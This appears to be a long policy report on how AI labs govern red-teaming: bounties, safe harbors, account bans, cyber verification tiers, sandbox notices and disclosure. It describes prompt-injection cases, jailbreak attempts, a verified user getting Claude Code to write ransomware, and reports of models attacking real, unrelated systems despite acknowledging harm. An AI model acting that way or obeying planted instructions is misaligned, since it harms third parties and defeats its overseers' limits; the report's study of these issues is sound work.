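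Hidden instructions are the least settled case. Under Microsoft's classification, extracting them by any method "is not considered to be a vulnerability", but Microsoft rates access to another user's messages as important if the messages are confidential. OpenAI might treat its own instructions as proprietary information and reward reports of their extraction, but the announcement mentions only reasoning, and the instructions in many custom versions of ChatGPT belong to someone else.

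Microsoft's view that extracting hidden instructions isn't a vulnerability should reassure people who have already seen some, since the company has little reason to pursue them. But most safe harbors cover research into vulnerabilities. If extraction isn't one, a researcher who sets out to do it may have less formal protection than one who looks for a way into other customers' data. Companies could fix this with one sentence saying that they permit extraction and don't want reports of it.

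### Who gets to test dangerous subjects

Labs have a good case for keeping some of this work private. A successful attack on a biological safeguard produces a dangerous answer and a prompt that can produce more of them. Offering $50,000 to anyone who could get such answers from a lab's public product would encourage strangers to collect them, and the lab couldn't easily tell the researchers from people who wanted the information. Private programmes also let testers attack a safeguard before release, when a failure puts nobody at risk. Anthropic gave a more practical reason for making its 2025 round invite-only. It said it wanted to give timely feedback on submissions, which would be difficult with thousands of entrants.

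Researchers usually reply that private programmes aren't independent, because the lab chooses the testers, the subject and the model, and decides what counts as success. Longpre and colleagues argued in their safe-harbor proposal that company access programmes can't replace independent research, partly because they represent too few communities and aren't independent of corporate incentives. Confidentiality adds to the problem. OpenAI's April 2026 biology programme put all findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, objected to the secrecy of OpenAI's first bounty in 2023, arguing that the public should know about risks a company chooses not to fix.

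Each side is right about part of the work. The danger lies mostly in the prompts and answers, which justifies keeping those private, but not letting the lab alone decide who may test whether a safeguard works or what outsiders may learn about the result. That concern doesn't apply to the bias study, which produces only harmless reference letters. Its exclusion rests on the older argument that labs can't fix such problems one by one. This is a fair reason not to pay a bounty for each biased answer, but a weak one for withholding permission to look for them, since a lab that has to retrain a whole model needs to know about patterns across many answers.

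Outsiders already do some of the work that labs' own programmes leave out. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and found large differences in what it would cost an attacker to break them. A lab that invites people to test only its own model can't produce that comparison. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched a public contest with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Such a contest gives people without an invitation a place to use their skills. But an organizer can't waive a lab's terms by itself, so entrants depend on whatever permission the labs have given for the contest. They would be unwise to assume that this permission covers the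 same prompts typed into their own accounts.

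## Why can allowed testing still lead to a block or a ban?

A tester can follow every rule of a bounty and still lose the account they used. In its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it makes no promise about suspensions or bans. A promise about accounts would be harder to keep than one about legal action, because the company's enforcement staff and software would need a way to identify researchers.

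### From a prompt to a ban

Suppose a tester registers an account, as Anthropic's bounty rules require, then plants instructions in a document telling Claude to send a harmless file to the tester's second account. This looks like attempted data theft to anyone who sees only the text.

The text first goes through classifiers, programs that sort it by the kind of policy violation it may contain. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company builds its classifiers from Claude models and can run several at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of harm. A lab could check for permission at this stage by labelling registered testers' accounts, but the report doesn't describe such a check.

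The product may withhold an answer even when the testing is allowed. OpenAI distinguishes between a refusal by the model and a system-level message, which blocks, slows or reroutes a request before the model finishes. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule. If the content can't be shown, OpenAI suggests retrying an allowed request with a narrower scope. That is sensible advice, but someone who follows it several times may look much like someone trying to get past the filter.

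Repeated flags can lead to a warning. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists common reasons for a warning, including attempts to get around safety filters and to exploit flaws to produce forbidden content. Ordinary red teaming often involves such attempts. OpenAI calls the warning a notice, not a suspension, but further violations can lead to permanent deactivation. For customers who use Claude through its programming interface (API), Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings to violations across the whole account, so one tester's prompts are counted together with their colleagues' prompts.

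If the activity continues, the lab may cut off access. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organization that uses GPT-5 and repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. OpenAI stops the organization's access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

OpenAI has separate rules for its specialised cybersecurity models. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off a whole organization unless the organization labels each user's requests with a "safety identifier". With identifiers, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. A university lab that shared one account without identifiers could lose access because of one student's experiment. Identifiers also carry a risk, at least for biology and chemistry. In an April 2026 version of its *Safety checks*, OpenAI said it couldn't unblock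 an individual identifier after blocking it from GPT-5.

The last step is an appeal. Banned Claude users log in with the banned account and fill in a form, and Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal. OpenAI asks for account details and any relevant context about how the person used the service. A tester could mention a bounty in the appeal, but neither company's page on warnings and appeals refers to research permission. A reviewer could have spared the tester an interruption by checking for permission before the warning or suspension.

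### The o1 warnings

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. ChatGPT showed users only a summary of this reasoning, written by a second model. Some users tried to extract the original reasoning with jailbreaks and prompt injection, and OpenAI began emailing them. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* quotes the emails, which flagged requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards". OpenAI added that users could lose access to the model after further violations.

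One of the emails went to Marco Figueroa, who had explored ChatGPT's sandbox that May. He managed Mozilla's bug bounty work on AI, so looking for ways past safeguards was part of his job. Lodhi reports in *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* that Figueroa was so absorbed in red teaming that he didn't notice the email until the next day. He complained that he was now "on the get banned list" and told OpenAI, "we are researching for good!"

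Other users said they got the warning for much less. Several, including Riley Goodside of the AI company Scale AI, blamed the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt, and another blamed "internal reasoning". They knew what they had typed and that an email had arrived, but they could only guess which rule connected the two. Both articles rely on Ars Technica's reporting and social media posts. Neither gives the number of emails sent, and neither reports that OpenAI went on to ban anyone.

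OpenAI hid the model's reasoning so that it could monitor the unfiltered thoughts without showing users anything that broke its safety policies, and it acknowledged that secrecy also gave it a competitive advantage. Willison objected that developers would no longer see how the model had evaluated their prompts. If OpenAI did warn users merely for mentioning the reasoning, those warnings would have gone to people who weren't trying to extract it.

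Eighteen months later, OpenAI opened the Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of such leaks. A finding like the one that brought Figueroa a warning might now earn a reward. But in the announcement, OpenAI didn't promise to leave alone the accounts of people who look for such leaks, so they could lose their accounts before they have anything to report.

### Reported suspensions and the technical safe harbor

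Some researchers have lost access altogether. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues wrote that they knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection (a chatbot developer) and Midjourney (an image generator) during public-interest research. Midjourney suspended the most. The group withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

The paper does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Southen lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and, because Midjourney also banned credit cards and email addresses, had difficulty opening new accounts. Southen co-wrote the paper, so its description of the case is first-hand but not independent.

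This evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how often. Longpre and colleagues call their sample imperfect because it includes only people who chose to do safety research, not those who were too worried to start. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Nobody can work out the risk to a typical researcher without knowing how many people ran similar tests and kept their accounts.

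The fear of suspension may matter more than the number of suspensions. Researchers often need the same account for other work, so a suspension could disrupt more than one project. In informal discussions, Longpre et al. heard from colleagues that some waited for others to go first, and that researchers might choose milder subjects, such as text instead of images. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without risking suspension, but this doesn't show how a filter in ChatGPT or Claude behaves.

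To remedy this, the paper proposed a technical safe harbor alongside its legal commitment. A company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. It would also offer independent and timely review of research proposals, run a transparent appeals process, and restore accounts it had wrongly restricted. The draft bars a company from limiting research because the results might hurt its interests. That rule would have been relevant to Southen, whose findings could have helped people with copyright claims against Midjourney.

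The proposal allows a company to check that a researcher is acting in good faith either before the research or after a suspension. An advance check prevents interruptions, but it suits planned studies better than accidental discoveries. A check after suspension is open to anyone, though it may come too late for an experiment that compares a model's answers from week to week. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from malicious users is hard to do cheaply, but they consider it tractable.

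### Security work blocked in 2026

Automated blocks became a problem for security professionals when labs added stricter cybersecurity filters. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which a red teamer asked Claude Code to help find interesting patterns in new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Claude Code returned an error stating that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, with a link to request an adjustment through the company's Cyber Verification Program.

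A few days later, after a verification process that Helton considered weak, Anthropic approved Helton for "dual-use" work, which can serve attack or defence, but not for writing ransomware. Helton then asked Claude Code to write ransomware, and it did. Anthropic's safeguards had earlier blocked a seemingly harmless question from the same professional. One person's experience can't establish how well the filters work in general.

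Other users complained too. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Register, counts more than 30 GitHub reports that April of blocks on seemingly harmless content, including prompts in Russian, cybersecurity coursework and structural biology work. That is very few complaints for such a widely used product, and only people who knew where to complain would have filed one. The most telling complaint came from users who had already been granted exemptions, but found that they didn't work through the API.

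OpenAI warns that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research while it calibrates them, and it expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. They could still affect a large portion of a security researcher's requests, because researchers send the kinds of requests the checks are designed to detect.

Most of these people were using a model to work on other systems, not testing the model or its environment. But someone who asks Claude to help test Claude's own sandbox could trigger the same filters.

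### What the ban figures can't show

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The earlier figures come from Anthropic's updates of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | about 4% |
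| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | about 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | about 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | about 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned a different mix of people, and the totals fit any of these explanations.

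Anthropic doesn't break down its ban figures by reason. It bans accounts for repeated violations of its *Usage Policy*, for breaches of its other terms, and for signing up from an unsupported country. In August 2025, Anthropic described its enforcement as a response to violations of the *Usage Policy* alone. By January 2026, it had added its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions to that description. If the count also began to include bans for these other reasons, part of the later increase may be unrelated to what people typed.

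Even if Anthropic had banned many researchers, they wouldn't stand out in these totals. A thousand banned researchers would make up fewer than one in 11,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026. The appeal figures don't separate out researchers either. Appeals in that period amounted to about 3.5% of bans, and people who didn't appeal may have accepted the decision, missed the form or opened another account.

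The number of overturned bans has another weakness as a measure of harm to research, because reviewers presumably check whether the user broke Anthropic's rules. Someone who jailbroke Claude without prior authorization did break them, so a careful reviewer might well uphold the ban even if the results were useful. The figures also leave out refusals, warnings and studies that people were afraid to start. Anthropic could make the figures more informative by publishing how many banned accounts belonged to registered bounty testers or verified security professionals.

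### How a lab can recognise a tester

A lab can treat testers differently only if it knows who they are. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to open accounts with an email address ending in "@wearehackerone.com", which ties the account to a HackerOne profile. They must also put their HackerOne name in a header, a line of information sent with each request. The header is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can type someone else's name into it. With both the email address and the header, Anthropic can more easily match suspicious traffic to a report.

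The address and header are the most direct way to mark a test of Anthropic's own systems, but they cover only the infrastructure and code in the bounty. Jailbreak researchers don't qualify, and people who come across a flaw in ordinary use will have done so from an unmarked account. Adding a header also takes technical skill that most users of a chat app don't have. Anthropic says the address and header help it investigate and confirm reports, but doesn't say that they protect an account from a ban.

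The Cyber Verification Program, which Helton joined, has a different purpose. It loosens Claude's cybersecurity filters for people who do security work. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and validating vulnerabilities. It is open to organizations and individuals on paid plans.
- Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing exploits, for up to 75 people in an approved organization.
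- Specialized Access covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews these applicants together with the US government.

Defense Access is the only tier individuals can apply for. They need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The tier requires multi-factor authentication, a login with more than one proof of identity. From 15 December 2026, that login will have to resist phishing, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys.

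Anthropic's bounty requires a working proof of concept with every report, but the limit on individuals may keep an independent bounty hunter from using Claude to write one. Defense Access covers "validation" of a vulnerability, while exploit development falls under Red Team Access. Whether the bounty hunter can get Claude's help therefore depends on whether Anthropic treats a proof of concept as validation.

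It is also unclear whether verification covers tests of Claude itself. Every tier covers independent bug bounty research if the researcher follows the bounty's rules. That could include Anthropic's own bounty, but Anthropic doesn't say so. The *Usage Policy* still applies in full, so approval probably doesn't count as the prior authorization that jailbreaking requires. Approval doesn't affect filters outside cybersecurity, and approved users may still get refusals. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

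Anthropic may also refuse some organizations entry to its *Cyber Verification Program*. An earlier October version listed reasons for refusal, such as Anthropic being unable to confirm what an applicant does. Anthropic also considers the laws of the country where an organization operates, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the programme's April expansion as part of a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

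Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, but not for Daybreak Red, though OpenAI says a few have Red as an exception. With Blue, they get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the standard safeguards still apply on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check and still get no extra freedom on the models that most need testing.

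OpenAI requires individuals applying for trusted cyber access to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and use a physical security key, and it excludes some regions. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that applicants go through a government ID check and the kind of customer screening that banks use. People who pass these checks can still lose access. OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue because of an error in its own verification process. It apologized and told them to reapply, but didn't promise to readmit them.

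OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit authorization to test. Daybreak doesn't itself authorize testing of OpenAI's products, though a bounty might do so for the products it covers. OpenAI's biology bounty comes closer to what a model tester needs, because OpenAI selects applicants to attack its own safeguards, though only on biology and only in the models it names.

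Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities, public bodies or civil society groups decide who gets research access. Each would receive its own API keys, choose its researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. A lab could trace a suspicious request to the institution without choosing the researchers itself. They cited as a precedent the University of Michigan's role as the intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

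They also saw that a lab could defeat the scheme's purpose by accepting only a few friendly partners. The scheme would do little for people who don't belong to an institution, such as Southen. An API key may not give access to everything in a consumer product, so a researcher studying ChatGPT's sandbox or connected services might still need an ordinary account.

| Means of recognition | What it proves | Does it cover testing the lab's own product? | Who is left out |
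|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne address and header (Anthropic) | A link to a HackerOne profile | Yes, for infrastructure and code | Jailbreak researchers; people who find flaws by accident |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | The identity of a person or organization | Unclear | Free users; individuals who need the higher tiers |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Identity and possession of a security key | Only with separate authorization | Minors; people in excluded regions or without a paid plan |
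| Biology bounty (OpenAI) | That OpenAI accepted the application | Yes, for named biology safeguards | Applicants OpenAI rejects; researchers on other subjects |
| Keys from universities (proposal) | That an institution vouches for the person | Yes | People without an institution |

Several of these methods verify a person's identity but not their intent. An ID check still discourages misuse, because the lab can trace the account to a real person. It may also discourage the researchers who most need protection. Longpre and colleagues withheld the names of people who wanted to stay anonymous, and someone who fears a lab's reaction has reason to hesitate before sending it their passport.

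### Researchers and impostors

Labs can't simply take people at their word, because if claiming to be a security researcher switched off a filter, attackers would make the same claim. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases of abuse between December 2025 and August 2026, argues that AI lets attackers attack more targets, faster and with fewer resources.

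Labs also have a reason to act against accounts, not only individual prompts. If a lab blocked bad requests but never suspended anyone, attackers could keep trying until a jailbreak worked. For example, if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting past a filter, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A ban harms an honest researcher more than a criminal. An attacker can come back under a false name, perhaps with a stolen card. A researcher who opens another account takes a legal risk and would have to admit to it when publishing the results. Longpre and colleagues warn that malicious users go on studying weaknesses that good-faith researchers have been discouraged from investigating. They don't measure how much research this has prevented, which would be hard, but researchers do have reason to hold back.

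Labs could reduce this harm without loosening their filters by having a person check a registered tester's registration before suspending the account. The filter would still block the tester's prompts. A block keeps dangerous material from the user, and a tester can learn from it whether the filter works. Closing the account ends the study and any other work that depends on the account. An impostor who registered would keep access for longer, but the filter would still apply to them.

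This would work well for studies of sandboxes, hidden instructions or bias, where a few more attempts do little harm. It suits biological weapons poorly because extra time is what an attacker needs, so selecting testers in advance makes more sense. The reviews would also require staff. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026, though registered testers are probably a tiny fraction of the people it bans. For its own bounty, Anthropic already collects the information a reviewer would need, because testers must open their accounts under a HackerOne address.

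## Can the product itself tell users where the limits are?

Someone who types "list files /" out of curiosity hasn't registered as a tester and may not know that AI labs run bug bounties. A lab's best chance of reaching that person is inside the product. For now, the rules they are most likely to have seen are the terms they accepted when they signed up.

### How long people spend on terms

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) had 543 undergraduates sign up for NameDrop, a made-up social network. Nearly three quarters agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. The survey then showed everyone the terms of service. Reading them should have taken about 16 minutes, but the students spent 51 seconds on average, and 93% agreed. About 98% of the students missed clauses the researchers had planted, which let NameDrop share data with the US National Security Agency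 and take a user's first-born child as payment.

*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the test with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. They spent 81 seconds on the terms, and 83% accepted a version that required them to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ".

People may read less carefully in a survey, where they have little at stake, than they would for a service they need. But an earlier study reviewed in the 2022 paper tracked more than 48,000 users of real software companies' sites and found that fewer than 0.2% opened the terms.

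The same review describes a more encouraging experiment from 2013. When 64 people got an "agree" box with a link to a 451-word policy, almost 80% ticked the box without following the link. Another group saw the text itself on the screen and spent close to a minute on it, long enough to read about half. A short text shown on the screen seems to get some attention, but it would have to be very short, because half of the students in the 2018 study spent 14 seconds or less on NameDrop's terms, long enough to read about 60 words.

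### Where a notice could appear

Besides its terms, a lab could put a notice in its documentation, the sandbox, an error message or the model's answers. It could also use security.txt, a standard file that websites publish for people who have found a security flaw.

| Place | Whom it reaches | When | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Developers and others who look things up | Before they start, if they check | Most people who wander in |
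| File or login message in the sandbox | People who explore the sandbox, and the model | On arrival | Users whose model doesn't pass it on |
| Error message | Anyone who runs into a block | At the block | Anyone who gets past a barrier that has failed |
| The model's answer | Anyone who asks | On request | People who don't think to ask |
| security.txt | Security researchers and their software | Usually when they have something to report | Nearly all ordinary users |

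Documentation helps people who plan ahead. Before running any code, a developer can learn from Anthropic's manual that Claude's code container has no internet access. But labs sometimes release features before documenting them, as Willison found with ChatGPT in January 2026.

On a shared computer, a login message appears when someone opens a command line. This doesn't work for chatbots because the model's software, not the user, opens the sandbox, and the user sees only the output that the model or the interface passes on.

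A file in the sandbox might work better. Figueroa's first request listed the sandbox's top-level directory, so he could have seen a file with an obvious name there before he went any further. OpenAI had already written much of the text for such a file in the bounty rules that Willison quoted, but Figueroa read those rules only after he had finished exploring.

An error message can explain a limit at the best time, just as someone reaches it. The one Helton got from Claude Code in April 2026 cited Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and linked to the programme where users could request an adjustment, though the block itself seems to have been a mistake. OpenAI tells users on a help page that an extra safety check doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule, and Anthropic makes a similar point about blocks in its *Usage Policy*. Users would be more likely to see these useful explanations if they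 appeared in the product, next to the check or block.

Error messages can't warn users when a barrier has failed. If a command returns another customer's files, the software has detected no problem and shows no error, although this is when the user most needs to know that they should stop. The lab has to give that warning earlier, somewhere other than an error message.

The standard for security.txt, RFC Editor's *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, defines a text file at a known location that both people and programs can read. OpenAI's version lists the address of its Bugcrowd page, an email address, an encryption key, and links to its disclosure policy and job listings. The file doesn't cover what anyone may test, so researchers have to follow the links to find out. In *security-txt*, an early description of the format, EdOverflow also wanted bounty programmes to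 use the file to define their scope.

### What intruders did when they saw a banner

A notice that people see is useful only if it changes what they do. In the closest experiments, criminologists showed warnings to people breaking into decoy computers.

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two randomized trials on computers built solely for intruders to attack. Only some of the computers displayed a warning banner once an intruder got in. The first trial used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, while the second used 502 and recorded 3,768. The banner significantly shortened intrusions, though for repeat intrusions the effect was weaker on computers with a fast connection. It didn't make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions.

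In *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) describe a later trial of a message about surveillance on a US university's network. Intruders who saw the message were less likely to type any commands during longer first visits. The researchers considered this "modest support" for the idea that such messages restrain intruders.

*Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa et al., 2017) examined what intruders did once inside. Its measures included navigation, or moving around the computer's folders, which comes nearest to a curious user's behaviour. According to *David Maimon*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the work, the banner had no statistically significant effect on navigation or on changes to file permissions. Holt (2017) concluded in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy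 Recommendations* that the banner hadn't deterred the intruders, particularly those with administrator privileges.

Maimon told START, a terrorism research consortium that helped fund the 2014 trials, that the results apply to most computers outside government and finance. He was talking about intruders, and it's hard to say how far the results carry over to people with ordinary accounts. Daily Dot reported that a decoy let someone in only after a randomly chosen number of login attempts, between 150 and 200. Anyone who had made that many guesses, or left a program to make them, already knew they weren't welcome, so a banner could serve as a threat but hardly as new information.

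A ChatGPT user who lists some files, by contrast, has an account, has used the product as intended, and may not know whether a limit exists. A notice could affect this user more than it affected the intruders, because the user may not have known about the limit. But a notice that sounded like a threat could scare people away from features the lab wants them to use. The decoy trials measured whether intruders left or did less, so they can't show whether a notice would keep users within the limits, which is what a lab would want to know.

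Police have bought online ads to warn people against denial-of-service attacks before they commit any offence. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) compared attack numbers in six European countries around seven such campaigns and found mixed effects, with no clear short-term reduction. Tone may affect whether people look at the ads. In a separate test of ads by Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, social messages drew more engagement than traditional deterrent ones, measured by clicks, scrolling and time on the page. Those measures can't show that social messages prevent attacks.

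Labs could get better evidence with little effort. They could show a short notice to a random half of users who open a sandbox's system folders, then compare how many in each half go on to try a blocked address or send a report.

### Asking the model for permission

A user who wonders whether a command is allowed may ask the chatbot, which could easily get the answer wrong. A model's training ends before its release, so its answers won't reflect later changes to the rules unless the lab supplies them or the model looks them up. In 2026 alone, OpenAI opened its safety bounty and changed its security rewards. An accurate answer can also mislead. A user correctly told that jailbreaks are out of scope for Anthropic's bounty, for example, might conclude that they are allowed but unpaid.

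Even a plain "yes, you may" from a chatbot might not bind the lab. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, consent has to come from someone entitled to control the access, and a lab would presumably object that its chatbot isn't such a person. The user could reply that the offence requires them to know the access was unauthorized, and that the lab's own product had led them to believe otherwise. That seems a fair argument for someone who asked a neutral question and believed the answer, but a much weaker one for someone who spent an hour talking the model into agreeing. If persuading the model were enough to create authorization, users could authorize themselves by jailbreaking it.

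Labs could avoid much of this by not having the model generate answers about permission. When a user asks what is allowed, the product could instead display fixed text written by the lab, or a link to the current rules, outside the model's reply, so the user knows who wrote it.

### Notices that anyone can write

A file in the sandbox has a different weakness, because people other than the lab can put text there. Users upload documents, and coding assistants work in folders that may have come from strangers. Someone could plant a file with a lab's name at the top and an invitation to test the internal network. A curious user might believe it, or a model might act on it, which would make the fake notice a prompt injection, much like the document Rehberger used to make Claude upload private data.

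A real notice can also confuse the model. Suppose a lab adds a file to ask users not to test the network. The model may treat this as an instruction to itself and refuse to install a software package, even though the product allows installs. The lab's notice, the user's request and any planted instructions all reach the model as text, and models still can't reliably identify which source to follow.

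Digital signatures help a little. OpenAI signs its security.txt, so a careful reader can use the company's public key to detect changes. But a model can't tell a valid signature from a pasted one unless it runs that check. For ordinary users, a safer place to state the limits is a part of the interface that neither the model nor an uploaded file can alter.

Even an authentic notice can be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the open internet. A person could be misled in the same way by a sandbox notice written before an update removed the isolation it describes. Labs that publish such notices would need to check them against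 the running system whenever it changes.

Labs also have to consider what attackers could learn from a notice. A kernel version can help someone look up known flaws, but anyone inside the sandbox can get it with one command, so printing it there reveals almost nothing. Details that users can't easily find themselves are more sensitive, such as how many flagged prompts lead to a suspension or the names of internal systems. A notice can leave these out and still tell users that other customers' files are off limits.

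### When an agent does the exploring

When a user asks an AI agent to find out what its sandbox can do, the agent may run dozens of commands and meet several blocks while the user is away. The user then gets a summary rather than the login message, files and error messages the agent saw, so the person who agreed to the lab's terms may never see a notice shown in the sandbox. Agents also tend to try another route when a command fails, and they can't tell from a bare "permission denied" whether they have hit a limit or a fault they should work around.

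Rules that software can read could remove some of the guesswork. Behring and Berg (2026), in *Machine-Readable Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policies*, propose a format for a policy file that an organization could link from its security.txt. The file would list the organization's systems, the testing it permits or prohibits on each, and any conditions. In one of their examples, a company permits automated scanning of its website at up to two requests per second. A program set to send three per second gets the result "conditions-not-satisfied". The company can also require testers to include a fixed phrase in their requests, similar to the header Anthropic asks bounty hunters to use.

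The proposal separates whether an organization wants reports about a system from whether it permits testing, a distinction human readers often miss. An organization can accept reports while prohibiting active tests. A prohibition overrides any permission, and if no rule covers an activity, a program reading the file must not assume permission. The most favourable result is "publisher-stated-permitted". Behring and Berg don't let programs reduce this to a yes-or-no value called "allowed", "authorized" or "safe", because the file records what its publisher has stated and doesn't establish legal authorization or a safe harbor.

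Behring and Berg also address forgery. Programs must treat every policy file as untrusted input, and a file counts only for the exact web host whose own security.txt links to it, so a stranger's file claiming to permit tests of OpenAI would have no effect. To use the format, OpenAI would have to add both a link and an expiry date to its security.txt, because Behring and Berg require the date and OpenAI's file doesn't have one.

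The format fits websites better than AI products. It can give testing permission only for web addresses, and it can list products only as subjects for reports. Users reach ChatGPT's sandbox through a conversation, so OpenAI would have trouble using this version to tell an agent that it may run what it likes in its own container. The four built-in activities are manual testing, automated scanning, fuzzing and testing with approved accounts. A lab could define another for jailbreaks, but programs that didn't recognize it would have to treat the policy as unsupported. The proposal is still a draft, dated September 2026, and expires in March 2027 unless renewed.

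An agent that knows the limits may still cross them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In October, the institute announced an investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in most runs but not all. They also found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Several other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. These were difficult hacking challenges with the usual cyber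 safeguards off, so the rates don't carry over to an assistant listing files for a curious user. Still, a model's correct answer about what is allowed is poor evidence that it will stay within those limits.

A lab would do better to have ordinary software check the rules than to rely on the model. The program that runs an agent's commands could compare each one with the published limits and pause any that they don't cover. It could then show the user the relevant rule and wait for an answer. This check would miss some cases because software can't always predict what a command will reach, and users who get too many prompts may approve them without reading. But it would at least show the notice to the person responsible for the agent.

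## Whom must a researcher tell, and what may be published?

Someone who comes across a flaw in an AI product usually has no duty to tell anyone. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and companies handle software flaws, writes in *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that it knows of no requirement to report a vulnerability to the affected company. But people who test under a lab's rules or sign its agreement usually accept conditions on whom they tell and when.

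### From private report to publication

Software security usually relies on coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw works out how to reproduce it and sends the details privately to the vendor, the company responsible for the product. The vendor checks that the flaw is real, judges how serious it is and prepares a fix, while both sides keep the flaw secret. They then agree on a date and publish an account of it, usually crediting the researcher. If several vendors share the flaw, or one doesn't reply, the researcher can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to help.

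A vendor that never finishes its fix could keep a researcher quiet indefinitely, so coordinators and research firms set deadlines. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. The centre may change the date if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the threat is especially serious or trivial. The security firm VulnCheck, under its own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, allows 120 days, but only seven if it finds that attackers are using the flaw. It also won't take part in programmes that prohibit publication.

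Labs often make permission to test depend on how researchers disclose flaws, because private reports are what the labs get in return. Anthropic's safe harbor depends on both testing and disclosure, so a researcher who tested carefully but published too early could lose protection for the testing too.

### What each programme lets researchers say

In its public bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish. It also asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to anyone else until it confirms in writing. Anthropic sets no deadline for that confirmation, so a researcher who never hears back has no date for publishing.

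Anthropic also promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws in other companies' services. A researcher who finds that a Claude Code flaw also affects a rival's coding tool can report the flaw in that tool to the rival. Because Anthropic asks for silence, the researcher should probably leave Claude out of that report until Anthropic confirms.

These terms don't cover jailbreaks, and Anthropic doesn't say whether someone who reports one by email must keep it confidential. Testers in its private model safety bounty join separately, so they can't assume the public bounty's support for publication applies to them. The confidentiality agreement they accept determines what they may say.

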